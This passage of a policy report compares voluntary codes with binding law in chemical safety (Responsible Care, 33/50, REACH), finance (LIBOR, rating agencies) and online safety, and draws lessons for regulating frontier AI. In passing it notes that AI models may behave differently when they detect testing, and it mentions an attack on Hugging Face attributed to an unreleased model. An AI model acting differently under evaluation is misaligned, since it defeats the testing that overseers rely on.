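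The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. Anyone who looked only at members' progress would have thought the programme was working. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped mainly by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

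The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from companies' reasons for joining. They looked for something that would make a company more likely to join without affecting pollution at the factory they were studying, and used conditions at the company's other factories. Political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade Dow to join but shouldn't by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. (This fails if cleaner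 methods spread from one plant to the other.)

An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found no reduction in pollution on average, and in some of its calculations members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The published version, from 2013, used 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The estimates changed enough between versions that the exact figure deserves little trust, but neither version found the promised benefit.

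Accidents are a counterexample. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that Responsible Care made accidents less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. If that is right, voluntary AI commitments should work better at preventing failures that are expensive for the developer than at preventing harm to others.

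The association eventually made the programme stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the pollution research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every participant needed independent certification from 2005. King says the research directly helped improve the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Good evidence that a voluntary programme was failing therefore led to a better voluntary programme, and Congress did not have to act.

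### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a voluntary programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They were 13% of those eligible but accounted for more than 60% of the releases.

In its final record of the programme, EPA (1999) reported that releases, including waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, fell by half, from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But because EPA measured from 1988, companies got credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed.

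The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already questioned the early results. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) calculated that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 came before the programme started and about 26% came from companies outside it, with some overlap between the two. An international treaty was also phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including two of the 17. The treaty doesn't explain the whole decline, since releases of the other 15 also fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995.

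EPA's totals allow a fairer test, which is whether participants sped up their reductions more than non-participants did once the programme began. The table gives the average yearly fall in releases of the 17 chemicals.

| | Before (1988–1990) | During (1990–1995) | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | +3.8 |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | +4.9 |

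Participants cut their releases faster than non-participants, but they had been doing so before anyone asked them to. After the request, non-participants' cuts sped up slightly more than participants' did. By this comparison, joining made no difference, although two years is a short period for judging the earlier trend.

Comparing the programme's 17 chemicals with other toxic chemicals gives a more favourable result. Before the programme, releases of both groups fell at about the same rate. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 fell by 47%, while releases of the others fell by 25%. The ozone treaty explains part of that gap. EPA's attention may explain some of the rest, if it worried companies that never signed as much as those that did. Innes and Sam (2008) found that companies joined partly to get gentler enforcement and to head off regulation, so the threat of law may have caused some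 of the reductions that EPA credited to cooperation.

Economists haven't settled whether such programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate in which some researchers find them quite effective and others find them useless or worse. But the compulsory reports did show which companies kept their pledges. Of the 779 companies with measurable pledges, 186 missed them. Those 186 had promised to cut 54 million pounds and cut 14 million.

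### Needing evidence in order to gather evidence

EPA chose the 17 chemicals because it already knew they were dangerous. It knew far less about most of the 62,000 chemicals on the American market when it began reviewing them in 1979.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed EPA to order companies to test a chemical, but only after EPA had shown that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. EPA also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, calls this a "Catch 22", because EPA needed data to justify ordering tests and usually had little. EPA could partly avoid this problem by relying on evidence of exposure, but it had little of that either.

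GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) reports that a single testing rule could take two to ten years. By 2007, EPA had ordered tests on about 200 chemicals. It also made voluntary testing agreements with companies from 1979, but in 1984 a federal court ruled that EPA couldn't use them in place of the formal process for chemicals that an official committee had singled out. EPA had in effect conceded that the tests were necessary by asking for them, and the Toxic Substances Control Act then required it to start writing a rule or explain why not.

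The act also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because they had to tell EPA immediately if they found evidence of a substantial risk. Only about 15% of the notices that companies filed before making a new chemical contained any health and safety data.

Restricting a chemical was harder still, because EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable and then choose the least burdensome remedy. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under its main power to do so, and none since 1990. In 1991 a court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, partly because EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail.

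### What companies supplied voluntarily

In 1998 EPA checked what information was publicly available on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. It looked for six basic kinds, such as whether a chemical is poisonous in a single dose, harms unborn children or damages wildlife. All six were available for only 7% of the chemicals, and none were available for 43%. The National Academies had already reported in 1984 that industrial chemicals were the least adequately tested of seven categories of substance, which also included drugs.

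EPA, the industry association and the campaign group Environmental Defense responded with the High Production Volume Challenge. Companies would "sponsor" their chemicals, supplying the missing information by the end of 2004, and EPA would order tests on any chemical without a sponsor. The Environmental Defense Fund's enthusiastic early announcement, *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*, described the first pledges as nearly 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

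Companies sponsored 2,222 chemicals and turned out to know much more about them than they had published. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reported in 2004 that 59% of the existing studies companies submitted, more than 6,800 in all, had not been public before. Companies proposed new tests to fill fewer than 10% of the required entries.

The programme then stalled. Denison counted the results for Environmental Defense in July 2007, two and a half years after the companies' deadline:

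| Status of the 2,782 chemicals | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Final data submitted | 40% |
| Sponsored but unfinished | 35% |
| No sponsor | 10% |
| Exempt or removed from the programme | 15% |

EPA had carried out its threat against only 16 of the 265 chemicals without a sponsor. Denison gave the industry a D and EPA a C-. His employer had helped set up the programme, so these grades are hard to dismiss as an opponent's complaints.

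Still, 40% of 2,782 is about 1,100 chemicals, more than five times the number EPA had tested by order in nearly 30 years. The new data were basic and EPA had not yet checked their quality, but this was a success for the voluntary approach. A badly designed law can produce less information than a voluntary request, so a government deciding whether to legislate should compare the voluntary programme with the law it would actually pass.

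### REACH and the American reform

The EU dealt with the problem by making companies responsible for the data. The European Commission proposed the REACH regulation in October 2003, and it took effect in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register the chemical and supply information about its hazards before it can legally sell it in the EU. The company must supply more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For the most worrying chemicals, it also needs permission, which generally means showing either that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

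European officials can therefore ask for evidence about a chemical's risks based only on how much of it a company makes or imports. They don't first need evidence that the chemical is risky.

In 2003 the Commission expected REACH to cost industry and its customers between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years. The European Environmental Bureau's *Too little, too late* cites industry data that put REACH at under 3% of chemical companies' regulatory costs, compared with 30% to 40% for energy. The Bureau campaigns for strict rules, and an average can hide a heavy burden on small firms. REACH reduces that burden by requiring less information at low volumes. Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation* notes that companies can also share a registration, but that producing the information may still be expensive.

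REACH has also been slow. The EU phased it in over 11 years to avoid overwhelming companies and regulators. Information about a chemical doesn't by itself restrict its use, and the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts only 11 restrictions adopted since 2022.

Amending REACH has proved harder still. The Commission announced a revision in 2020 and postponed it several times, and its own review board rejected a draft in September 2025. The Commission dropped the full revision in April 2026 because it thought companies needed legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Council of the EU records that the Commission will make technical changes through committees instead. The EU changed its AI Act in less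 than nine months, so amendments don't always stall, but they are more likely to once an industry has spent years adapting to a law.

The United States reformed its 1976 act in 2016. EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. EPA must also decide whether each new chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk before companies can make it, and has deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. Congress also dropped the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome remedy. Unlike REACH, the amended act doesn't generally require a standard set of data before a company can sell a chemical. EPA has used its new powers slowly, and did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024.

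### Which evidence was decisive

| Change | Evidence that probably mattered most | What else helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High Production Volume Challenge, 1998 | 43% of high-volume chemicals had no basic public data | EPA's threat to order tests |
| Outside certification in Responsible Care, 2005 | Members were no cleaner than comparable non-members | Public criticism |
| REACH, 2006 | Existing EU law produced too little information, too slowly | Support for a precautionary approach |
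| US reform, 2016 | EPA had tested few chemicals and restricted almost none | State laws, and an industry that wanted uniform national rules |

Legislators passed both laws on evidence that data on chemicals were missing and that existing law could not fix this. Neither law depended on a new disaster or on proof that a particular chemical had injured large numbers of people. Evidence of missing data is easier to collect than proof of harm, because an official can count the chemicals that lack data without knowing which of them are dangerous.

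The failures of the voluntary programmes seem to have mattered less. The Commission proposed REACH before the American Challenge's deadline, so the missed deadline can't have been the reason for the proposal. In the United States, nine years passed between Denison's report and the reform. Lack of evidence doesn't explain the wait, because GAO had already asked Congress in 2005 to consider strengthening EPA's powers. The industry's support was probably more important, and it came after states had begun to write their own rules. The 2016 act overrode some of those rules, and AI companies now want a similar bargain from Congress.

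### How far the comparison with AI holds

The American state AI laws have a problem that closely resembles the one with the 1976 law, because a developer may have to investigate an incident to find out whether it must report it. REACH avoids this problem because its duties depend on tonnage, which is easy to measure. AI laws could use computing power in the same way, and the EU and California already use it to decide which models their laws cover. A legislature could require a fixed set of information about every model above a computing threshold, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

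The unpublished chemical studies suggest starting with a duty on AI companies to hand over existing test results. If these companies also know much more than they publish, the duty would produce information quickly and cost little. It should cover reassuring results as well as alarming ones, and set a minimum amount of testing. Otherwise, companies would have the same reason to avoid testing that the 1976 act gave chemical producers.

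People who prefer voluntary commitments also have reason to want compulsory reporting. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because non-members had to report their emissions too, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. If every frontier developer had to publish the same few figures, such as the share of its agents' work that it monitors, researchers could find out whether companies that sign a commitment behave differently from those that don't.

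The comparison is much weaker for setting a safety standard. Benzene has the same properties it had in 1988, so a good test of it stays valid for decades, whereas developers replace their AI models within months and can change what a model can do by giving it new tools. Governments had also agreed internationally on the basic tests for chemicals before the Challenge began, but AI has no equally settled set of tests. An AI model, unlike a chemical, may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

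An 11-year phase-in was tolerable for chemicals, most of which had been on the market for decades, but a similar one for AI would be too slow, since it would end in 2037 if it started now. A duty that begins when a company sells its product would also not cover models that are never released, such as the one chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

Frontier AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in one respect. EPA faced tens of thousands of chemicals and thousands of companies, which is a large part of why writing a separate rule for each chemical was hopeless. At most a few dozen companies build frontier models, so a regulator could question each one and do so again whenever the models changed.

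## What turned voluntary codes into law: finance

In finance, voluntary arrangements for American investment banks, the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR and credit rating agencies each gave way to law after a crisis or a scandal, whereas neither of the chemical laws needed a new disaster. The LIBOR case supports fairly well the popular lesson that crises prove voluntary rules don't work, but the other two mostly show that the rules themselves were weak.

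### The investment banks that opted in

In the early 2000s no US agency had clear legal authority to supervise certain large investment banks as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the subsidiaries that traded securities, but not the parent companies. In 2004 it created a voluntary programme to fill this gap. A bank that joined let the SEC supervise the entire group, and in return could use its own models to calculate how much capital its trading business needed. Joining also satisfied an EU directive that could otherwise have restricted the bank's European operations. The SEC directly supervised five groups this way: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

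Each group had to report whether its capital, roughly its assets minus its debts, was at least 10% of its assets after adjusting them for risk. It also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans.

*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2008) lists many warning signs. Before Bear Stearns joined the SEC's voluntary supervision program, SEC staff knew that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities were growing and had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that it borrowed heavily and that its risk managers lacked expertise in mortgages. Two of its hedge funds collapsed in June 2007. The staff discussed these risks but did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing.

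Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every $1 of capital, so a fall of just over 3% in their value would have wiped out its capital. It could still pass the 10% test because the formula counted apparently safe assets at only a fraction of their value.

In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by good collateral. Bear Stearns had started the month with about $21 billion of liquid assets, more than four times what the SEC required, but within days it was close to bankruptcy. JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By late September Lehman had failed, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

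SEC chairman Christopher Cox announced on 26 September that the programme was ending. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the banks' freedom to withdraw, which he thought had weakened the SEC's perceived mandate.

The SEC Inspector General's findings only partly supported Cox, although he said they supported him. Bear Stearns collapsed even though it had met the capital and liquidity requirements, and the Inspector General's office thought this raised serious questions about whether those requirements were adequate. The office did not try to establish what caused the collapse. The SEC's liquidity test assumed that a bank with good collateral could always borrow. More than a year before it failed, Bear Stearns had used a more realistic 60-day test of its own that did not assume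 this. Making the SEC's test compulsory would not have fixed the flaw.

There is some evidence for Cox's explanation. The Inspector General's outside expert found that SEC staff acted as though they had no mandate to make Bear Stearns raise capital while its ratio stayed above 10%. But a bank that left the programme would have lost its favourable capital treatment and might have faced restrictions in Europe. SEC staff, who called the Inspector General's report "fundamentally flawed", had a different explanation. They compared the crisis to a fifteen-foot storm surge and said they had built a ten-foot levee when international standards called for eight feet. The staff were defending their own work, but regulators elsewhere had relied on much the same standards.

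In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which let regulators put large financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision without their consent. It also stopped the largest banking groups that had received government rescue money from escaping that supervision by giving up their banks. These provisions addressed Cox's complaint about opting out. Other parts of the law called for stricter standards.

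### How banks manipulated LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, ran it. HM Treasury's *Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimates that contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on the rate, including business loans and interest-rate derivatives.

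Every day, each bank on a panel of at most 18 estimated the rate at which it could borrow in a given currency for a given period. A bank did not need to have borrowed anything to submit an estimate. A contractor discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest.

Suppose the average included eight banks, and one lowered its estimate by 0.04 percentage points without falling into the discarded group. LIBOR would drop by 0.005 points. On a $10 billion contract paying three months' interest, that would move about $125,000 from one party to the other.

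Banks had two reasons to give false estimates. Traders could profit from small changes in LIBOR, and during the financial crisis a high estimate could make a bank look as if it was in trouble. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, found that Barclays had done so for both reasons. Staff had taken traders' requests into account, and managers worried about press coverage had ordered lower estimates. People raised LIBOR problems with the bank's compliance department three times, but it never dealt with them properly.

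Newspapers questioned banks' LIBOR estimates in 2008, long before regulators punished anyone, and that June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the Bank of England suggestions for reform. According to the FSA's internal auditors, Barclays kept understating its borrowing costs until May 2009. FSA managers later pointed out that LIBOR had lacked external accountability and that neither submitting estimates nor running the benchmark was a regulated activity.

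On 27 June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, and US authorities imposed a further $360 million in penalties. British ministers then asked Martin Wheatley, an FSA managing director, to review LIBOR. He found that the banks largely policed themselves. The committee overseeing LIBOR included people from the banks that supplied the estimates, and its membership was not public.

Wheatley also found a gap in the law. The FSA could fine Barclays only because the misconduct was connected to other business the FSA regulated, and it had limited power to discipline the individuals involved. He recommended regulating both the banks' submissions and the administration of the benchmark. *Independent review into LIBOR published* quotes Treasury minister Greg Clark as saying that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed".

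A financial services bill was already before Parliament, so ministers added the changes to it. Submitting to LIBOR and administering it became regulated activities in April 2013, nine months after the Barclays fine, and Parliament made manipulating the benchmark a specific crime.

LIBOR is good evidence that a voluntary arrangement can fail for lack of enforcement. The rule required honest estimates, but banks broke it for their own benefit and nobody independent was checking. Law couldn't fix the benchmark's other weakness, which was that banks were making so few unsecured loans to one another that even an honest estimate was often guesswork. In 2017 the FSA's successor announced that it would stop pressing banks to submit estimates after 2021, and most LIBOR rates ended in 2021.

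### The rating agencies' code

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a group of national regulators, published a code on conflicts of interest, disclosure and the quality of ratings. Agencies could follow each provision or explain why they hadn't.

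In January 2006 the European Commission decided not to legislate but named findings that might lead it to reconsider. CESR (2006), a report by the Committee of European Securities Regulators, records two such findings, unsatisfactory compliance and new circumstances such as a serious market failure. Either could be enough, whereas British ministers required all five of their conditions for an AI law to be met.

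The Commission asked CESR to monitor compliance, and in December 2006 CESR found that four agencies' own codes matched the international code "to a large extent". CESR had no supervisory powers, so it relied on the agencies' answers and a survey of about 17 interested parties for evidence of what the agencies did in practice. Respondents generally thought that agencies did a good job when they first rated complex securities, such as those built from mortgages. Some worried that agencies monitored these ratings too little afterwards, and others worried that investors couldn't check whether agencies followed their codes.

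Those complex securities soon caused enormous losses. As American homeowners defaulted in 2007 and 2008, the agencies downgraded large numbers of mortgage securities they had rated highly.

CESR (2008) still found "no evidence" that regulating the agencies would have affected the problems with these ratings. But it thought the industry's proposed reforms were too weak. It recommended an international body to set standards and publicly name agencies that broke them, with regulation as the probable next step if that failed.

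The Commission chose to legislate. Compliance Week reported that officials faulted the code for giving the option to explain instead of comply, lacking any "robust mechanism of control", and being too lenient in many areas. Making the code binding could fix the first two faults, but fixing the third would also require the EU to write stricter rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* followed in September 2009. According to the recitals on the ESMA website, which explain the law's purpose, agencies had been slow to reflect worsening markets in their ratings. The law therefore covers conflicts of interest and internal governance, and requires agencies to test their methods against past results. It also bars authorities from interfering with the content of ratings. This protects agencies from political pressure, but it also means an agency can obey the law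 and still issue ratings that are badly wrong.

Patchy compliance was probably a smaller problem than the code's content. A later review found that only seven of 21 agencies had implemented the 2008 version of the code, but these included the three largest (Investment Executive, *IOSCO reports progress on code of conduct for credit rating agencies*). However, one European review compared only the agencies' published codes and did not check whether the agencies followed them (Risk.net, *CESR*).

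### A broken promise or a bad rule

Banks subject to binding capital rules also failed in 2008. IndyMac collapsed in July, and on 25 September, the day before Cox's statement, regulators seized Washington Mutual in the largest bank failure in American history. The failures of 2008 alone are therefore not enough to show that making the SEC's programme compulsory would have saved Bear Stearns.

It is more useful to ask whether companies followed the rule and whether following it would have prevented the harm.

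| | Did companies follow the rule? | Would following it have prevented the harm? | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC programme | Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity tests | No | Weak standards, and supervisors who didn't act on warnings |
| LIBOR | Barclays and several other banks didn't | Mostly | No independent enforcement |
| Rating agencies' code | The largest agencies mostly did on paper | Probably not | Weak standards and little inspection |
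| Binding bank capital rules | Many banks did until shortly before they failed | No | Weak standards |

The difference matters a great deal to the earlier threshold rule. Let *e* be the share of the loss that a rule would prevent if everyone followed it, and *k*, as before, the share of promises that companies already keep. If a law secures full compliance without changing the rule, its added effect is

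*r* = *e* × (1 − *k*)

A government gains little by enforcing a rule that doesn't work, as some illustrative numbers show. In a case like LIBOR, *e* might be 0.4 and *k* 0.3, so *r* is 0.28. In a case like Bear Stearns, *e* might be 0.05 and *k* 0.9, so *r* is only 0.005. With the earlier loss of $500 billion and cost of $2 billion a year, the first law is worth passing if the yearly chance of harm exceeds about 1.4%, and the second only if it exceeds 80%.

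Cox's supporters could reply that voluntary programmes have weak standards because companies won't join strict ones. This is probably their best argument, and it applies to AI companies too, since each writes its own safety framework. It explains less about the SEC's programme, because supervisors who could compel banks used similar capital standards. The formula also leaves out that a law lets a regulator improve a rule later. That power has value only if the regulator uses it, and the SEC's staff did not press Bear Stearns hard even on the risks they had identified.

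By the earlier test for incidents, the Hugging Face attack revealed a gap in OpenAI's commitments more than a breach of them, so a statute that only copied the company's 2023 promises would not have prevented it. If auditors found that a company had promised to monitor its agents and then switched the monitoring off to save time, the case would be much more like LIBOR.

### Why the warnings did not suffice

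In each case, somebody had relevant information before the crisis. SEC staff had recorded Bear Stearns's growing mortgage holdings, but the programme had no limit at which they had to intervene. Officials heard suspicions about LIBOR when no regulator was clearly responsible for it. CESR conducted its survey while house prices were still high, and satisfied users can't identify ratings that will fail only in a downturn.

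Concern about competitiveness also made stricter rules less attractive. The SEC Office of Inspector General notes that one worry before the crisis was that American regulators required too much capital compared with foreign ones. Governments now hear a similar argument about AI. It can be right, but it doesn't show that existing safeguards are adequate.

Hindsight makes these warnings look more decisive than they were. Public inquiries also seldom examine voluntary codes that work, so these three failures can't show how often such codes fail. But they suggest that a government should decide in advance who must respond to a warning, and give that person the power to investigate.

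### The faults of laws written after a crisis

A crisis makes legislation easier to pass, but it doesn't show which law would work. The EU regulated rating agencies only 16 months after its committee of securities regulators, CESR, had found no evidence that regulation would have helped. That finding deserves some caution, because CESR was partly judging its own 2005 advice against regulation and its consultation drew only 26 responses. A lack of evidence also doesn't prove that regulation would have failed. Still, after that finding, the law's supporters should have explained which bad ratings their rules would have prevented.

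Laws written after a crisis can also cover too many companies. The Dodd-Frank Act applied stricter supervision to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress decided that this burdened too many medium-sized banks and raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023. Stricter supervision might not have saved it, but its failure shows how hard it is to tell an excessive rule from a useful one when banks are doing well.

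LIBOR illustrates another danger, which is that a law can penalize companies for volunteering. Only the banks on the panels submitted estimates, although many more businesses used the benchmark. Regulation gave these banks new costs and legal risks that they could avoid by leaving the panels. HM Treasury's review anticipated this and suggested that regulators might need powers to make banks take part.

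A frontier AI law could create the same incentive if its duties applied only to companies that had signed a commitment or given AISI access to their models. The most cooperative companies would then have a reason to stop cooperating. Duties based on computing power, like those in the EU and California, avoid this because a company can't escape them by withdrawing from a commitment.

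## What turned voluntary codes into law: online safety

British ministers legislated on online safety because familiar harms, such as child abuse images, terrorist propaganda and bullying, persisted after years of voluntary cooperation with technology companies, not because of any single crisis. The EU meanwhile agreed voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation with many of the same companies. Because it monitored the codes differently, only the hate speech code produced figures that could be compared from year to year.

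### Britain's route to the Online Safety Act

Cooperation had worked well in some areas. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that internet companies help to fund, has tracked down child abuse images since 1996 and asked companies to remove them. In October 2017 the government proposed extending this approach in its Internet Safety Strategy green paper, a consultation document that suggested a code of practice for social media, regular transparency reports and a levy on companies. RPC's *Online platforms* (2017) notes that the Digital Economy Act 2017 already required ministers to issue a voluntary code.

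Early in 2018, ministers told Parliament they would start with voluntary measures but "consider regulation if necessary" (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* reproduces the answer). They did not say what would make it necessary, but by May they had decided regulation was necessary.

The UK Government's *Government response to the Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper* (2018) contains the most persuasive reason for replacing voluntary codes with law. Only five companies answered the consultation, and they accounted for 12 of the 39 sites, apps and games that the children's charity NSPCC had identified as the ones children used most. These companies also described strong safety records that didn't match what users reported.

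The Internet Watch Foundation told ministers that self-regulation had been hugely effective, while the NSPCC said that earlier voluntary codes had brought no significant, lasting change. Both could be right, because child abuse images are illegal and fairly easy to define, whereas bullying often depends on context. The government acknowledged significant gaps in the research but announced legislation, describing the industry's performance as "mixed" in *New laws to make social media safer*.

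| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green paper | October 2017 | – |
| Decision to legislate | May 2018 | 7 |
| White paper with detailed proposals | April 2019 | 11 |
| Draft bill | May 2021 | 25 |
| Bill introduced in Parliament | March 2022 | 10 |
| Online Safety Act passed | October 2023 | 19 |
| Duties on illegal content enforceable | March 2025 | 17 |

The process took seven years and five months, and the main duties to protect children followed in July 2025. Elections, changes of prime minister and the pandemic caused some of the delay. Ministers also argued for years about content that was legal but harmful to adults, then dropped most of the duties covering it in November 2022.

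Passing a law did not guarantee that it would take effect, either. Parliament approved age checks for pornography sites in the Digital Economy Act 2017, but ministers never brought that part into force and abandoned it in 2019. Children did not get this protection until 2025.

### The evidence in the white paper

The UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* says that American technology companies made 113,948 reports of child abuse material connected to Britain in 2018, 39% more than in 2017. It also says that all five terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017 had an online element, and that one in five children aged 11 to 19 said they had experienced cyberbullying in the past year.

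Much of this evidence could not show whether companies were failing. More reports of abuse material might mean more abuse or better detection, so a company that searched harder for it would raise the total. The evidence on users' experiences was also limited. Ministers wrote that only 41% of respondents thought companies took their complaints seriously, but that was 66 of the roughly 160 people who chose to answer the question.

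Ministers' better argument for a law was that some companies were not cooperating. Facebook reported removing more than 14 million pieces of terrorist and extremist content in 2018, but Islamic State used over 100 platforms that year, including smaller ones with looser rules. As the leading companies improved, some of the problem moved to other platforms, where Facebook's promises did not apply. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible, said that "the era of self-regulation for online companies is over" (UK Government's *UK to introduce world first online safety laws*).

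The evidence on children's mental health was weaker. A review commissioned by the government's chief medical officers found that screen use was associated with anxiety and depression but did not establish that it caused them. Ministers decided this was too little evidence to justify rules on screen time. They did include content that encourages suicide or self-harm in the planned rules, although their evidence on that was also mostly about association. For example, 23% of 595 young people who had died by suicide had used the internet in a way related to suicide, such as searching for methods.

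### Molly Russell's death and the inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017. Her case became widely known in January 2019, when her father said that Instagram had helped to kill her. The public reaction drew attention to self-harm content less than three months before the white paper appeared, but it can't explain the decision to legislate, which ministers had announced in May 2018.

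According to evidence at the inquest, which ended in September 2022, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way.

A coroner can use an inquest to demand records and establish in detail what happened to one child, but not how many others are in similar danger. The medical review covered many children but could not explain any particular death.

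The bill was already in Parliament when the coroner reached a conclusion, so it did not prompt the legislation. The conclusion probably helped protect the parts about children, which ministers kept two months later when they dropped the duties on legal content for adults. The Act also lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, help coroners by obtaining information about a dead child's use of an online service.

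### A hate speech code with outside testers

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. The Commission then organised regular tests, each lasting about six weeks. Charities and a few public bodies reported posts they believed broke national hate speech laws, then recorded how fast each company responded and whether it removed the post.

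| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 63.6% |

Wahl (2018) reported in *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive* that by January 2018 every company was reviewing most reports within a day. In its *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019), the European Commission credited the code with quick progress and considered a removal rate just above 70% satisfactory, because reviewers can't always easily tell illegal hatred from protected speech.

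The threat of law may partly explain these results. In 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove illegal content. IAPP's *Monitoring report finds tech companies responding to flagged content* quotes Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, saying that she could consider additional measures "if efforts slow down". The tests had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the code from that of these threats.

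Efforts then slowed, although the fall in removals is less clear than it looks. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) shows that one Lithuanian LGBT rights group made 1,002 of that round's 4,364 reports. Companies removed about 94% of the posts reported in Lithuania. Without that group's reports, the overall removal rate for 2020 would have been about 64%, close to the later results, instead of 71%.

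The group can't be the reason reviews slowed. Even if companies had reviewed all its reports within a day, they would still have reviewed about 87% of the other reports that quickly, far above the 64% reviewed within a day in 2022. Outsiders can check this because the Commission published how many reports each organisation sent.

The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) found that companies removed posts 25.4 percentage points more often when reports came through channels reserved for trusted organisations than when they came through ordinary ones. The gap had been 4.8 points in 2018. Testers who used only the reserved channels would have overestimated how often companies removed posts that the public reported.

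### A disinformation code with self-chosen reports

The Commission called for a code on disinformation in April 2018 and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed that October. The code had 15 commitments, but each signatory chose which ones applied to it, decided how to carry them out and reported on its own progress.

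Facebook said it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, and Google reported 314,288 actions against advertising accounts in the EU under its policy on misrepresentation. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) explains why these numbers were of little use. Some of the policies covered misleading advertising in general, and many figures were global, so officials couldn't tell what had happened in Europe. The companies also provided no data on whether their tools led people to rely more on trustworthy sources.

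A total means little without something to compare it with. Disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts would be an excellent result if 2.2 billion had existed and a poor one if there had been 10 billion. The hate speech tests avoided this problem because the testers knew how many posts they had reported.

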